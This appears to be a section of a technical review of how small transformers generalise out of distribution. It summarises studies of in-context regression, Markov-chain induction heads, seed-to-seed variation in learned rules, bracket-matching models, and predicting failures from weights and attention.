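Goddard and colleagues trained their models only on vectors of length 1, but those trained on caps of at least 45° also handled shorter vectors well. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) instead tested coefficients larger than any in training.

Their tasks are polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable. In training, the inputs and coefficients lie between −1 and 1. The examples have no noise, so $n+1$ distinct examples determine a polynomial of degree $n$. They trained a 12-layer transformer for each degree, then drew the test coefficients from the range $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$ and left the input range unchanged.

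For every degree, error was close to zero at $\sigma = 1$ and rose abruptly at larger $\sigma$. The table gives the mean squared error for degree 1. The last two columns, derived from the distribution of the coefficients, give the error from always predicting 0 and the error from exact regression with every prediction clipped to the range −2 to 2, the widest range of outputs that can occur in training.

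| $\sigma$ | Transformer | Always 0 | Exact but clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 44.4 | 26.0 |

Some increase in error is unavoidable for any imperfect method, because multiplying the outputs by 10 multiplies squared errors by 100. The errors of the kernel methods that Naim and colleagues used for comparison grew by about that factor between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$, while the transformer's error grew by a factor of three million. Least squares, ridge regression and a gradient step all give predictions proportional to the outputs in the prompt, so none of them describes this model outside its training range.

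The clipped rule comes much closer to the transformer's error, within about 5 per cent at $\sigma = 7$ and $\sigma = 10$, although the transformer is clearly worse at 3 and 5. Naim and colleagues observed such saturation directly, with predictions levelling off at fixed *boundary values*. They propose two causes for the wider failure.

The first is the normalisation that many transformers apply just before the output, which limits the size of the final vector. Naim and colleagues prove that this sets a fixed bound on every prediction. But when they retrained the model without the final normalisation, the error at $\sigma = 10$ rose to 35.98. They conclude that the original model was not merely clipping the output of a correct internal rule.

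The retraining test does not fully support that conclusion. The retrained model still normalises its vectors before each attention and MLP step, so each step can add only a limited amount to the vector at the final position. The other contribution to that vector is the new input $x$, which this sweep keeps between −1 and 1. The model's predictions are therefore still bounded, however large the outputs in the prompt become.

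Another control is also hard to interpret. Naim and colleagues divided the outputs in each prompt by their scale, then multiplied the prediction by the same scale, and report that the pattern of failure remained. This is surprising if only the coefficients change, because without noise the rescaled prompts should look the same at every $\sigma$.

Their second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few examples. They measure this with the *effective context size*, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. It equals 10 when ten positions share the weight equally and 1 when a single position receives all of it. In the first layer of the degree-1 model, it fell to about 1.8 at $\sigma = 9$. But $\sigma$ here was the range of the new input, not of the coefficients as in the table, so this result does not show that attention also concentrates in the table's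 sweep.

The interventions give little support to the idea that concentrated attention is the main cause. Flattening the attention weights of a trained model did not restore accuracy, and neither did training with flatter attention from the start. Models with linear attention, which has no softmax, failed in the same general way.

### Markov chains

Unlike regression prompts, which consist of separate examples, text is a continuous sequence. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies in-context learning on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Each sequence comes from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context.

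A *unigram* rule predicts each token according to its overall frequency in the context. A *bigram* rule looks only at what followed earlier copies of the current token. If token $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a successor, and that successor was $j$ in $c_{ij}$ cases, the bigram estimate for a vocabulary of $k$ tokens is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

The added terms reflect the assumption, correct for this training distribution, that all transition probabilities are equally likely before any context is seen. In the context a b a b a b b a, both tokens occur four times, so the unigram rule gives b a probability of 0.5. Each of the three earlier a's was followed by b, so the bigram rule gives b a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. An induction rule that copies only the token after the most recent earlier a would predict b with certainty.

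Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer transformers learn the bigram rule. The layers work as in ordinary induction, but the second spreads its attention over all earlier matches for the current token, so its output reflects how often each token followed the current one. They call this mechanism a *statistical induction head*.

The models first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then followed the unigram rule, and then switched rapidly to the bigram rule. The unigram rule seems to delay learning of the bigram rule. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where token frequencies carried no useful information, the models learned the bigram rule sooner, even when tested on the original distribution. Unlike the midpoint shortcut in the copying task, the unigram rule leaves errors on the training data, so training can eventually replace it.

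*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that this work assumes unlimited data and does not examine how robust a model is to a change in the distribution of chains. The second objection is slightly too strong, since Edelman and colleagues did train models on one distribution of chains and test them on another, though they did so to study the speed of learning. For a model that has learned the formula above, a change of distribution should matter mainly in short contexts. With two possible tokens, if a token is always followed by the same successor, the formula gives that successor a probability of 0.8 after three observations and 0.99 after a hundred.

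In a Markov chain, the earlier token that matters is always the same distance back. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) instead make each new token depend on one of the last $m$ tokens, chosen at random. The probability $\lambda_g$ of looking back $g$ places differs between sequences, but the table $\pi$ of transition probabilities is the same in all of them, so the model can store $\pi$ in its weights and needs to infer only the $\lambda_g$.

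D'Angelo and Flammarion build a three-layer transformer that does this. The first layer calculates how well each of the last $m$ tokens explains the token $y_k$ at each position $k$:

$$\gamma_k(g) = \frac{\pi(y_{k-g} \to y_k)}{\pi(y_{k-1} \to y_k) + \dots + \pi(y_{k-m} \to y_k)}$$

Here $\pi(a \to b)$ is the table's probability that token $b$ follows when the chosen earlier token is $a$.

Suppose there are two tokens, $m = 2$, and $\pi$ repeats the chosen token with probability 0.9. If the sequence so far ends in b a a, then for the last token, looking back one place scores 0.9 and looking back two places scores 0.1. The second layer averages these scores over the sequence. The third multiplies the averages by a constant $\beta$ and applies a softmax to estimate $\lambda_g$. This is one step of mirror descent, a method related to gradient descent and suited to probabilities.

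They report that trained transformers matched the construction not only in their predictions but also in their attention patterns and learned transition table. The best possible predictor has no simple formula, but D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that, for a suitable learning rate, one step of mirror descent approximates it when the sequence contains little evidence about $\lambda$. It is therefore hard to distinguish one step of mirror descent from the best possible predictor on short sequences, but longer ones reveal a difference.

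Stronger evidence can also distinguish mirror descent from other simple methods, such as the standard expectation–maximisation algorithm. One step of expectation–maximisation uses the averaged scores directly as estimates of $\lambda_g$. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, both methods give 0.7 for the first weight when $\beta$ is about 2.1. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, expectation–maximisation gives 0.9, while mirror descent with the same $\beta$ gives 0.84.

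The construction also implies an OOD failure. Because $\pi$ is part of the weights, the model would compute wrong scores and make wrong predictions on a sequence generated with a different table, however long the context. A statistical induction head would not have this problem with a new table on ordinary Markov chains, because it estimates transition probabilities from the context.

### Same predictions, different steps

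Researchers call least squares and ridge regression algorithms, but in this report's terms they are rules, because several procedures can compute each of them. A network could compute least squares by inverting $X^\top X$, by updating its estimate one example at a time, or by taking many gradient steps. A sweep compares only outputs, so it can't distinguish exact versions of these procedures, just as it can't distinguish the two algorithms for induction. Akyürek and colleagues note that their measure of agreement also compares only outputs.

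Procedures that stop early are easier to tell apart. Suppose the inputs have a mean square of $s$ in one direction, independently of the other directions. After $K$ gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, a fraction $(1 - \eta s)^K$ of the error in that direction remains. With $\eta = 1$ and five steps, no error remains when $s = 1$, but 59 per cent remains when $s = 0.1$. Inverting the matrix leaves no error in either case. A sweep that reduces $s$ in one direction can therefore show whether a model with few layers behaves like a short run of gradient descent, as long as the smaller inputs don't cause other problems.

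When a linear layer exactly matches one gradient step, its prediction $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$ is also a sum of the known outputs, weighted by how similar each input is to the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this is closely linked to kernel smoothing, which predicts from weighted averages of nearby examples. Both descriptions fit the same layer, so finding the expected weights would not favour either one.

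Akyürek and colleagues looked for the steps by training small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from a transformer's internal vectors. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares estimate of $w$ from around layer 12. They recovered $X^\top y$ much less well in a control model trained with a fixed $w$, which could do the task without learning from its prompt.

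The order fits an algorithm that first computes $X^\top y$ and then solves for $w$. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use $X^\top y$, so finding it does not favour either method. A probe can also recover information that the model never uses. A stronger test would replace the encoded estimate of $w$ with a different vector $w'$ and check whether the prediction changes to $w' \cdot x$.

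## Comparisons across many models trained on the same data

Akyürek and colleagues' probes describe only the transformers they examined, and a different random seed can lead to a different rule. Researchers therefore train many models with the same procedure and compare their answers on out-of-distribution inputs to see how much the models vary.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs used the same pretrained BERT and the same data, and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the examples. On new examples from the training distribution, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

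The OOD test contained pairs such as "The chef thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the chef". A model gets these pairs wrong if it predicts that a sentence implies any other sentence built from the same words. Accuracy on swapped pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Even the best model did not apply a grammatical rule reliably, so models trained with different seeds differed mostly in how heavily they relied on shared words. No model scored above 4 per cent on pairs that turn a passive sentence into an active one, such as "The chef was thanked by the waiter" and "The chef thanked the waiter". A study of a single model would have found the failure on passives with any of the seeds, but its result on swapped pairs would have depended on which seed it used.

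McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally attractive minima and that chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes their finding that the models that did relatively well on shared-word pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, with a region of higher loss between them.

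Choosing the seed with the best in-distribution score is unlikely to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment in which the smaller version of BERT was fine-tuned 1,000 times on another language task. The 15 per cent of seeds with the highest validation scores were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on a test set for the same task. Validation scores were a better guide to test scores for the larger BERT, whose runs differed much more.

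### Two rules for forming a question

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which is called the *hierarchical* rule. The *linear* rule instead moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "The bird has seen the cat that can sing" into "Has the bird seen the cat that can sing?" For "The bird that can sing has flown", the hierarchical rule gives "Has the bird that can sing flown?" and the linear rule gives "Can the bird that sing has flown?" The training questions fit both rules, but the rules give different answers on the OOD questions.

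The models also learned to copy statements unchanged, some of which could have a clause inside the subject, as in "The bird that can sing has flown". When no statements in the training data had such a clause, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule, which suggests that fewer than about 6 per cent of runs would. When all the copied statements had one, most seeds learned the rule. In-distribution accuracy was 100 per cent in both cases.

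With a mixture of statement types, OOD accuracy settled at 0 or 100 per cent in some runs and kept oscillating between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart in others. In-distribution accuracy stayed steady in every run. For an oscillating run, the choice of checkpoint affects which rule a researcher would report.

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct sentence structures in the copied statements. With fewer than five, models handled the structures they had seen but not new ones. With about five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, most runs committed to one rule. More variety did not always favour the hierarchical rule. When 99 per cent of the copied statements had no clause inside the subject, varying the structures of the remaining 1 per cent led models to commit to the linear rule.

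Average accuracy can hide differences between models. A mean of 70 per cent could come from ten models that each apply a rule inconsistently, or from seven that always apply it and three that never do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found both patterns when they trained models on question formation, using 80 random seeds for each design (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025). Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models scored 100 and some scored 0. They also trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into a low and a high cluster.

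By the $3/n$ bound, a researcher needs about 60 training runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rule that appears in one run in 20.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used such variation to test whether a model's attention on in-distribution inputs reveals its OOD rule. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The *counting rule* returns true if

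$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The *nesting rule* also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before one has opened. Every true string in the training data satisfied both rules, and every false string satisfied neither. The string below satisfies one rule but not the other.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
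| $o(j) - c(j)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule returns true. The nesting rule returns false because the count is negative at position 3, which Li and colleagues call a violation. Their OOD test contained 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each bracket and at least one violation. They defined OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a model labelled false, so the counting rule scores 0 per cent and the nesting rule scores 100 per cent.

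The models had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. Training used one of three levels of weight decay, which discourages large weights. Each combination had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five sets of initial weights with three data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent in-distribution accuracy.

Their OOD answers formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule, with 66 models labelling every OOD string true. Another tended to follow the nesting rule, although only 28 models scored 90 per cent or more and only three labelled every string false. The third contained 18 one-layer models that labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. They scored about 55 per cent because that share of the OOD strings began with a closing bracket.

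This first-symbol heuristic cannot be the rule these models used in distribution, because it gets half of the false training strings wrong. Li and colleagues propose that it comes from a *vestigial circuit*, which was useful early in training and which the model later learned to suppress, but only on in-distribution inputs. One-layer models that ended with the counting rule often passed through a stage with the same 55 per cent accuracy. The heuristic also survived only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded components.

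A single rule could also explain both behaviours. Suppose a model returns true when the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule is correct on all the training data, where every true string starts with an opening bracket and every false string has unequal counts. On the OOD strings, the counts are always equal, so the model's answer depends only on the first bracket. Such a model would have nothing to suppress. The check on the first bracket could still be left over from early training, since it never causes an error on the training data.

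Depth strongly affected which rule a model learned. One-layer models never learned nesting, two-layer models tended towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. Weight decay favoured counting in models with one or three layers but nesting in models with two. The number of heads had no detectable effect. In models of the same design, changing only the initial weights or only the data order could change OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, though most differences were smaller.

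### Heads that track violations

These models produce their label at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how much attention each head gives each bracket from that marker. A head *tracks violations* on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other bracket, or if it gives every violation less. On the example string, a head that gives position 3 a weight of 0.4 and every other bracket at most 0.15 tracks violations. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

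Nearly all models with hierarchical heads had *violation-detecting* heads, *sign-matching* heads, or both. A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does so only if the string has more closing than opening brackets overall, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should favour non-violations there, but a quarter of the heads that matched signs in distribution switched to favouring violations. No training string had both a violation and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

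No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which makes sense because a head can separate violations from other positions only if an earlier layer has compared the running counts. A hierarchical head therefore indicates that the model has computed something required for the nesting rule but not for the counting rule.

Among two- and three-layer models, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head on in-distribution data scored above 50 per cent OOD. Of all the models that scored above 50 per cent OOD, 68 per cent had such a head. Li and colleagues also tested their predictors on models not used for fitting. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting model, where 0.5 is chance.

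| Information used | Random held-out models | Held-out depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The low value of 0.54 is not very surprising, because models with the same depth and weight decay differ only in their seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads had no detectable effect. The design therefore gives almost no basis for ranking these models, but the last column shows that attention patterns carry information about which rule a particular seed produced.

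In a second test, Li and colleagues examined 79 question-formation models that shared one design. They looked in the first three layers for heads that, just before the question begins, place more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of in-distribution sentences. About 76 per cent of the 59 models with such a head favoured the hierarchical rule OOD, compared with roughly 40 per cent of the other 20. Since about two thirds of all 79 favoured that rule, knowing whether a model has such a head only modestly improves predictions of which rule it will favour. One reason may be that the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in the in-distribution sentences, so a head that serves the linear rule could meet the same definition.

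### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

To test whether the bracket models depend on these attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads on OOD strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. It raised OOD accuracy in models with sign-matching heads on OOD strings. Ablating one head at a time had the same effects, though weaker, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

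A sign-matching head can therefore accompany the nesting rule and still interfere with it. Suppose an early layer marks position 3 of the example string as a violation, and the model returns false if enough of this mark reaches the end. Equal attention over the six brackets gives the mark about a sixth of the weight, while a head that favours the other positions gives it less. The head's pattern predicts nesting because it depends on the mark, but it also makes the model less likely to act on the mark. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads either are a side effect of learning the rule or malfunction out of distribution. They reject the idea that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common.

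Li and colleagues found the reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they instead classified heads by their in-distribution behaviour, which is what the predictions use, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The reversal shows that a predictive pattern can work against a rule, but not that the heads used for prediction usually work against it.

The same ablation lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average. Its effects in and out of distribution correlated at 0.24, so ablating these heads only on in-distribution strings would reveal little about their importance elsewhere. The correlation may be low partly because the in-distribution changes were so small, averaging six of the 1,000 validation strings. Li and colleagues propose that redundant circuits compensate in distribution and become unreliable out of distribution. Counting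 could be one such circuit, because equal attention to every bracket is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that comparison is enough to label every training string.

In the question-formation models, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed mean OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left in-distribution accuracy perfect. The models may not use these heads, or other components may compensate for their loss.

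### Prediction without a known cause

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should also judge an interpretation by whether it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, even if the pattern it describes does not cause that behaviour. They compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without tracing the mechanism. Their ablations support part of this argument, because the results on one distribution were a poor guide to the other. Work on bracket models has also found misleading attention patterns, which is another reason not to treat a pattern as a description of the algorithm.

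But finding a correlation across models requires many comparable models whose OOD behaviour is already known. A developer who has trained one large model doesn't have these, and anyone who can write inputs that distinguish the possible rules can test the model on them directly. Attention patterns would be more useful if a relation learned from small models also held for a large one, or for inputs that nobody knows how to write. The score of 0.73 on unseen combinations of depth and weight decay is limited evidence of such transfer, because the task and training data stayed the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold for real-world models.

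*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses causal information about a single language model to predict whether its individual answers are right. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies within a given range, and an out-of-distribution version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The method finds the part of the model's internal vectors that encodes a quantity the task requires. It then copies this part from a test input into runs on other inputs and checks whether those runs now produce the model's answer to the test input. If they do, the method predicts that the answer is right.

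Across five tasks, the method of Huang and colleagues improved the average score for ranking right answers above wrong ones by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. This doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues, because they predicted differences between models, while Huang and colleagues predicted differences between inputs to one model. Their method doesn't require a population of models, but it does require a known mechanism and in-distribution examples with verified answers.

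### Why seeds find different attention patterns

Some features of training vary much less than others from seed to seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that, across seeds, heads attending to the previous token tend to appear after about 1,000 training steps but in different places in the network. A claim about when such heads form may therefore hold for another seed even if a claim about a particular head does not.

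Abilities that depend on several heads can appear at much less regular times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved training checkpoints. In one test, a model was given a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. The ability appeared abruptly, at times that varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters.

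Baherwani and colleagues then took attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and patched them into the one before it. Patching up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, and these heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, as in an induction circuit. They chose the heads for each prompt by their effect on that same prompt, so the ability may need more heads in general than this result suggests. In the largest models, the sets chosen for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for random sets.

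Experiments on tasks where the correct attention pattern is known suggest why the timing varies. In one task, each output bit depended on whether a fixed subset of 16 input bits contained an odd number of 1s. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped when heads learned to attend to the right subset for an output bit. The order in which the output bits were learned changed with the seed. Longer inputs made the patterns harder to learn. Biasing attention towards the correct bits removed the delay, which indicates that learning the pattern was the main difficulty.

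These delays only partly explain the differences in OOD rules. Longer training may help a model that hasn't yet learned to copy, but the bracket models that relied on counting had almost no training errors left to correct.

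## Predicting failures by reading a model's weights and attention

Li and colleagues needed hundreds of comparable models to connect attention patterns with OOD rules. A researcher with only one model can try to infer its algorithm from its weights and attention, find an input on which that algorithm should fail, and test the model on it. A correct prediction is strong evidence for the inferred algorithm if the researcher made it before seeing the result and other plausible algorithms would have led to a different prediction.

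### Repeated blocks of letters

One informal study illustrates the method with very small models. Each training sequence was a random six-letter block repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The experimenter trained three attention-only transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. One had two layers, one had a single layer, and one had a single layer with *smeared keys*. Smeared keys mix each position's key with the key of the position before it, so that one layer can match on the preceding token as an induction head does.

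To see what a component does with a letter, the experimenter used a copying score based on the work of Elhage and colleagues. Multiplying the matrices along a path through the network gives a single matrix $M$, whose entries show how much each input letter raises or lowers the score of each output letter. The copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, the factors by which it multiplies vectors that otherwise keep their direction. A score near 1 suggests that the path makes the letters it carries more likely, and a score near −1 suggests that it makes them less likely. With two letters, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and a score of 1, and each letter raises its own score most. The score is only a summary, however. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1 and a score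 of 0.5, although each letter raises the other letter's score more than its own.

In all three models, the direct path from input to output, which bypasses attention, scored very close to −1, so the current letter reduces its own probability of coming next. This helps on the training data, where the next letter is the one five places before the current letter and matches the current letter only 1 time in 26. Two of the four heads in the smeared-key model suppressed other recent letters in the same way.

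The experimenter predicted from the weights that the models would do badly on blocks such as AABBCC, where half of all letters repeat the one before. Only about 1 in 20,000 training blocks has this form. On such blocks, the average loss (the negative natural log of the probability given to the right letter) rose from 1.24 to 2.31 nats in the smeared-key model and from 1.40 to 2.31 nats in the two-layer model.

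Ordinary induction would also have trouble with these strings, because each letter has two successors. A model that split its prediction evenly between the two would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on each letter after the first block, and would average about 1.3 nats over the whole sequence. The measured loss is much higher, which favours suppression. Losses at each position would be better evidence than averages, because suppression should make the second letter of each pair hard to predict and the change to a new letter easier, while induction should have trouble with both.

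Neither model had solved the task even on ordinary sequences. The first six letters are random, so each adds at least $\ln 26$, or 3.26 nats, to the total loss, while the other 18 are fully predictable. The lowest achievable average is therefore 6 × 3.26/24, or 0.81 nats per letter, and 0.71 if the first letter is not scored. If the models did as well as possible on the first block, they gave the right letter a typical probability of only 0.41 to 0.57 after it. So the failure on AABBCC was a more severe form of a weakness the models already had.

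The experimenter then predicted that the two models would diverge on a kind of string that never appears in training. Each test string began with two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF. The two-layer model seemed to copy from the earliest occurrence of a letter, so it should continue with XYZRST. The smeared-key model seemed to copy the letter five places back, so it should continue with ABCDEF. The table gives the average loss on the last 12 letters for each continuation.

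| Continuation | Smeared keys, one layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The prediction for the two-layer model was clearly right. A loss of 6.42 corresponds to a probability of 0.16 per cent for the right letter, far below the 3.8 per cent of a random guess, so the model must have assigned high probability to other letters. A positional rule that always copies from the first six positions would cause this, but ordinary induction would not, because it could continue ABCDEF from the second letter onwards. Inserting an extra letter between the two blocks would distinguish the positional rule from copying the earliest match, because it would shift the positions without changing which letters follow each other.

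The result for the smeared-key model is less convincing. If it only copied the letter five places back, it would get every letter of the third block wrong in the first row, but its average loss there was 0.99. Ordinary induction explains the result better. It cannot predict the first letter after F in either continuation, because F has not occurred before. When the block starts again, induction correctly predicts A after F in the second row, but in the first row it predicts A after T, and the right letter is X. One extra failure in 12 letters, with the loss of a random guess, would add 0.27 nats to the average, which is close to the measured difference of 0.26.

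### Adding one to a binary number

*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to a task that small transformers mostly solve. The models had to add one to a binary number, which means changing the last 0 to a 1 and every 1 after it to a 0, as in 1011 → 1100. The task is recursive because a carry from one digit requires adding one to the rest of the number. An encoder read the number and a decoder wrote the answer one digit at a time.

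Attention maps suggested how the models did this, and Zhang and colleagues tested their ideas by interfering with the decoder as it wrote. When they changed digits it had already written, it could still complete the answer. When they moved the position vector that marks the start of the carry to a random place, the model wrote a 1 followed by 0s from there. They concluded that the model finds the position where copying should stop, copies the digits up to it, writes a 1, and fills the remaining places with 0s. For 1011, it copies the first 1, writes another 1, and adds two 0s to give 1100.

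This algorithm cannot produce the right answer for a number made up entirely of 1s, and the models failed on these numbers every time. The answer to 111 is 1000, which is one digit longer than the input, and 111 contains no 0 to turn into a 1. The models' notation also has a separate symbol for the leading 1, so the usual 1 followed by 0s would begin with the wrong symbol.

According to the abstract, the reconstructed algorithm correctly predicted 91 per cent of failures. In the detailed results, that figure is the share of failures, at one learning-rate setting, in which the answer was one 0 too short, such as 100 instead of 1000. The algorithm did not fully predict this error. Taken literally, it would write the ordinary symbol for 1 where the symbol for a leading 1 belongs. Zhang and colleagues saw that the model wrote the leading symbol correctly and then stopped too early, which they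 attribute to confusion between the two symbols. The algorithm therefore predicts which inputs fail, but part of the explanation for the missing 0 came after the test. Zhang and colleagues also do not make clear whether they derived the failing inputs before they saw accuracy drop at the longest carries.

A simpler explanation is that models fail on rare inputs. Among the numbers from 1 to 131,072, the largest training range, only 17 are all 1s in binary. Rarity would explain failure on these numbers, but not why the answers are one 0 short. On the other hand, models trained with the digits in reverse order also tended to fail at the longest carries, even though Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a different algorithm for them. Those models write 0s until they write a 1, then copy the rest. When the experimenters changed one of the written 0s to a 1, the model switched to copying and finished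 without error in about 93 per cent of cases.

The two explanations are compatible, because the rarity of some cases can explain why training didn't fix the flaw. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, a follow-up by Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), reports that showing the rare cases more often during training partly solved the problem.

The reconstruction also depends on how the model was trained. At lower learning rates, the attention head that marks the carry disappeared, and the models followed the reconstructed algorithm less closely on longer numbers. When training included carries across at most three digits, models trained at a low learning rate lost more test accuracy, although their training accuracy was still nearly perfect.

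For a second task, Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation only after the models had failed. The models had to list the labels of a branching tree. If the root is *a*, its left branch *c* and its right branch *t*, the input gives them in the order a, c, t. A *preorder* listing keeps this order, so a model can copy the labels and skip the brackets in the input. An *inorder* listing gives c, a, t, so the model has to hold back each root until it has finished the left branch. On unseen trees, the models succeeded at preorder listing and failed completely at inorder listing. The researchers suggest that inorder listing has no shortcut that works without a memory for unfinished branches. The result is consistent with this, but also with a general difficulty in reordering labels.

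### Two facts that do not combine

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) also started from a known failure, but their explanation led to predictions they could test. Their eight-layer transformers had to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. For example, a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born.

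The training data described 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. It included all 40,000 individual facts, but its combined facts drew on only 95 per cent of them. The OOD test combined facts from the other 5 per cent. After about 14,000 steps, the model fitted the training data but got at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations from the larger group right. With about 50 times more training, it got almost all of them right, a delayed generalisation called *grokking*. OOD accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

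Wang and colleagues located the computation using activation patching and the *logit lens*, which decodes an internal vector as if it were the model's final output. They found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact and store its result (Michelle in the example) at layer 5. The upper layers then use this result to retrieve the second fact. Because a standard transformer has separate parameters in each layer, the upper layers need their own copy of every fact they retrieve. The held-out facts never occur as the second step during training, so nothing in training leads the upper layers to store them.

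The model's accuracy on individual facts was over 99 per cent, so it had learned the held-out facts. When a combination started from a held-out fact, Wang and colleagues also found the correct intermediate result at layer 5, so the first step works OOD and the second fails.

The explanation also implies that a model with the same parameters in its lower and upper layers should be able to use any fact at either step. Wang and colleagues trained such a model, and it learned to combine the held-out facts, though much more slowly than the ordinary ones. This supports the explanation, but sharing parameters also reduces the model's capacity and makes it apply the same operations twice, which could also explain the result. A more specific test would combine one held-out fact with one ordinary fact. If the explanation is right, a model without shared parameters should succeed when the held-out fact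 comes first and fail when it comes second.

The models did succeed out of distribution on a different task, which was to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. They retrieved both facts in the lower layers at the same time, so they needed only one copy of each fact. Here too, the analysis came after the result, but the same explanation accounts for both the failure and the success. If the explanation were instead that transformers cannot combine separately learned facts, it would have wrongly predicted failure on the comparison task.

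Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to explain how quickly the model learns. Training included nine combined facts for every ordinary individual fact, so memorising everything means storing about 380,000 facts, while the two-step circuit needs at most 80,000, even with two copies of each. A stronger penalty on large weights should therefore favour the circuit and speed up generalisation, and it did. This prediction concerns only in-distribution accuracy, and learning the circuit faster would not put the held-out facts into the upper layers.

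### Modular arithmetic with held-out coefficients

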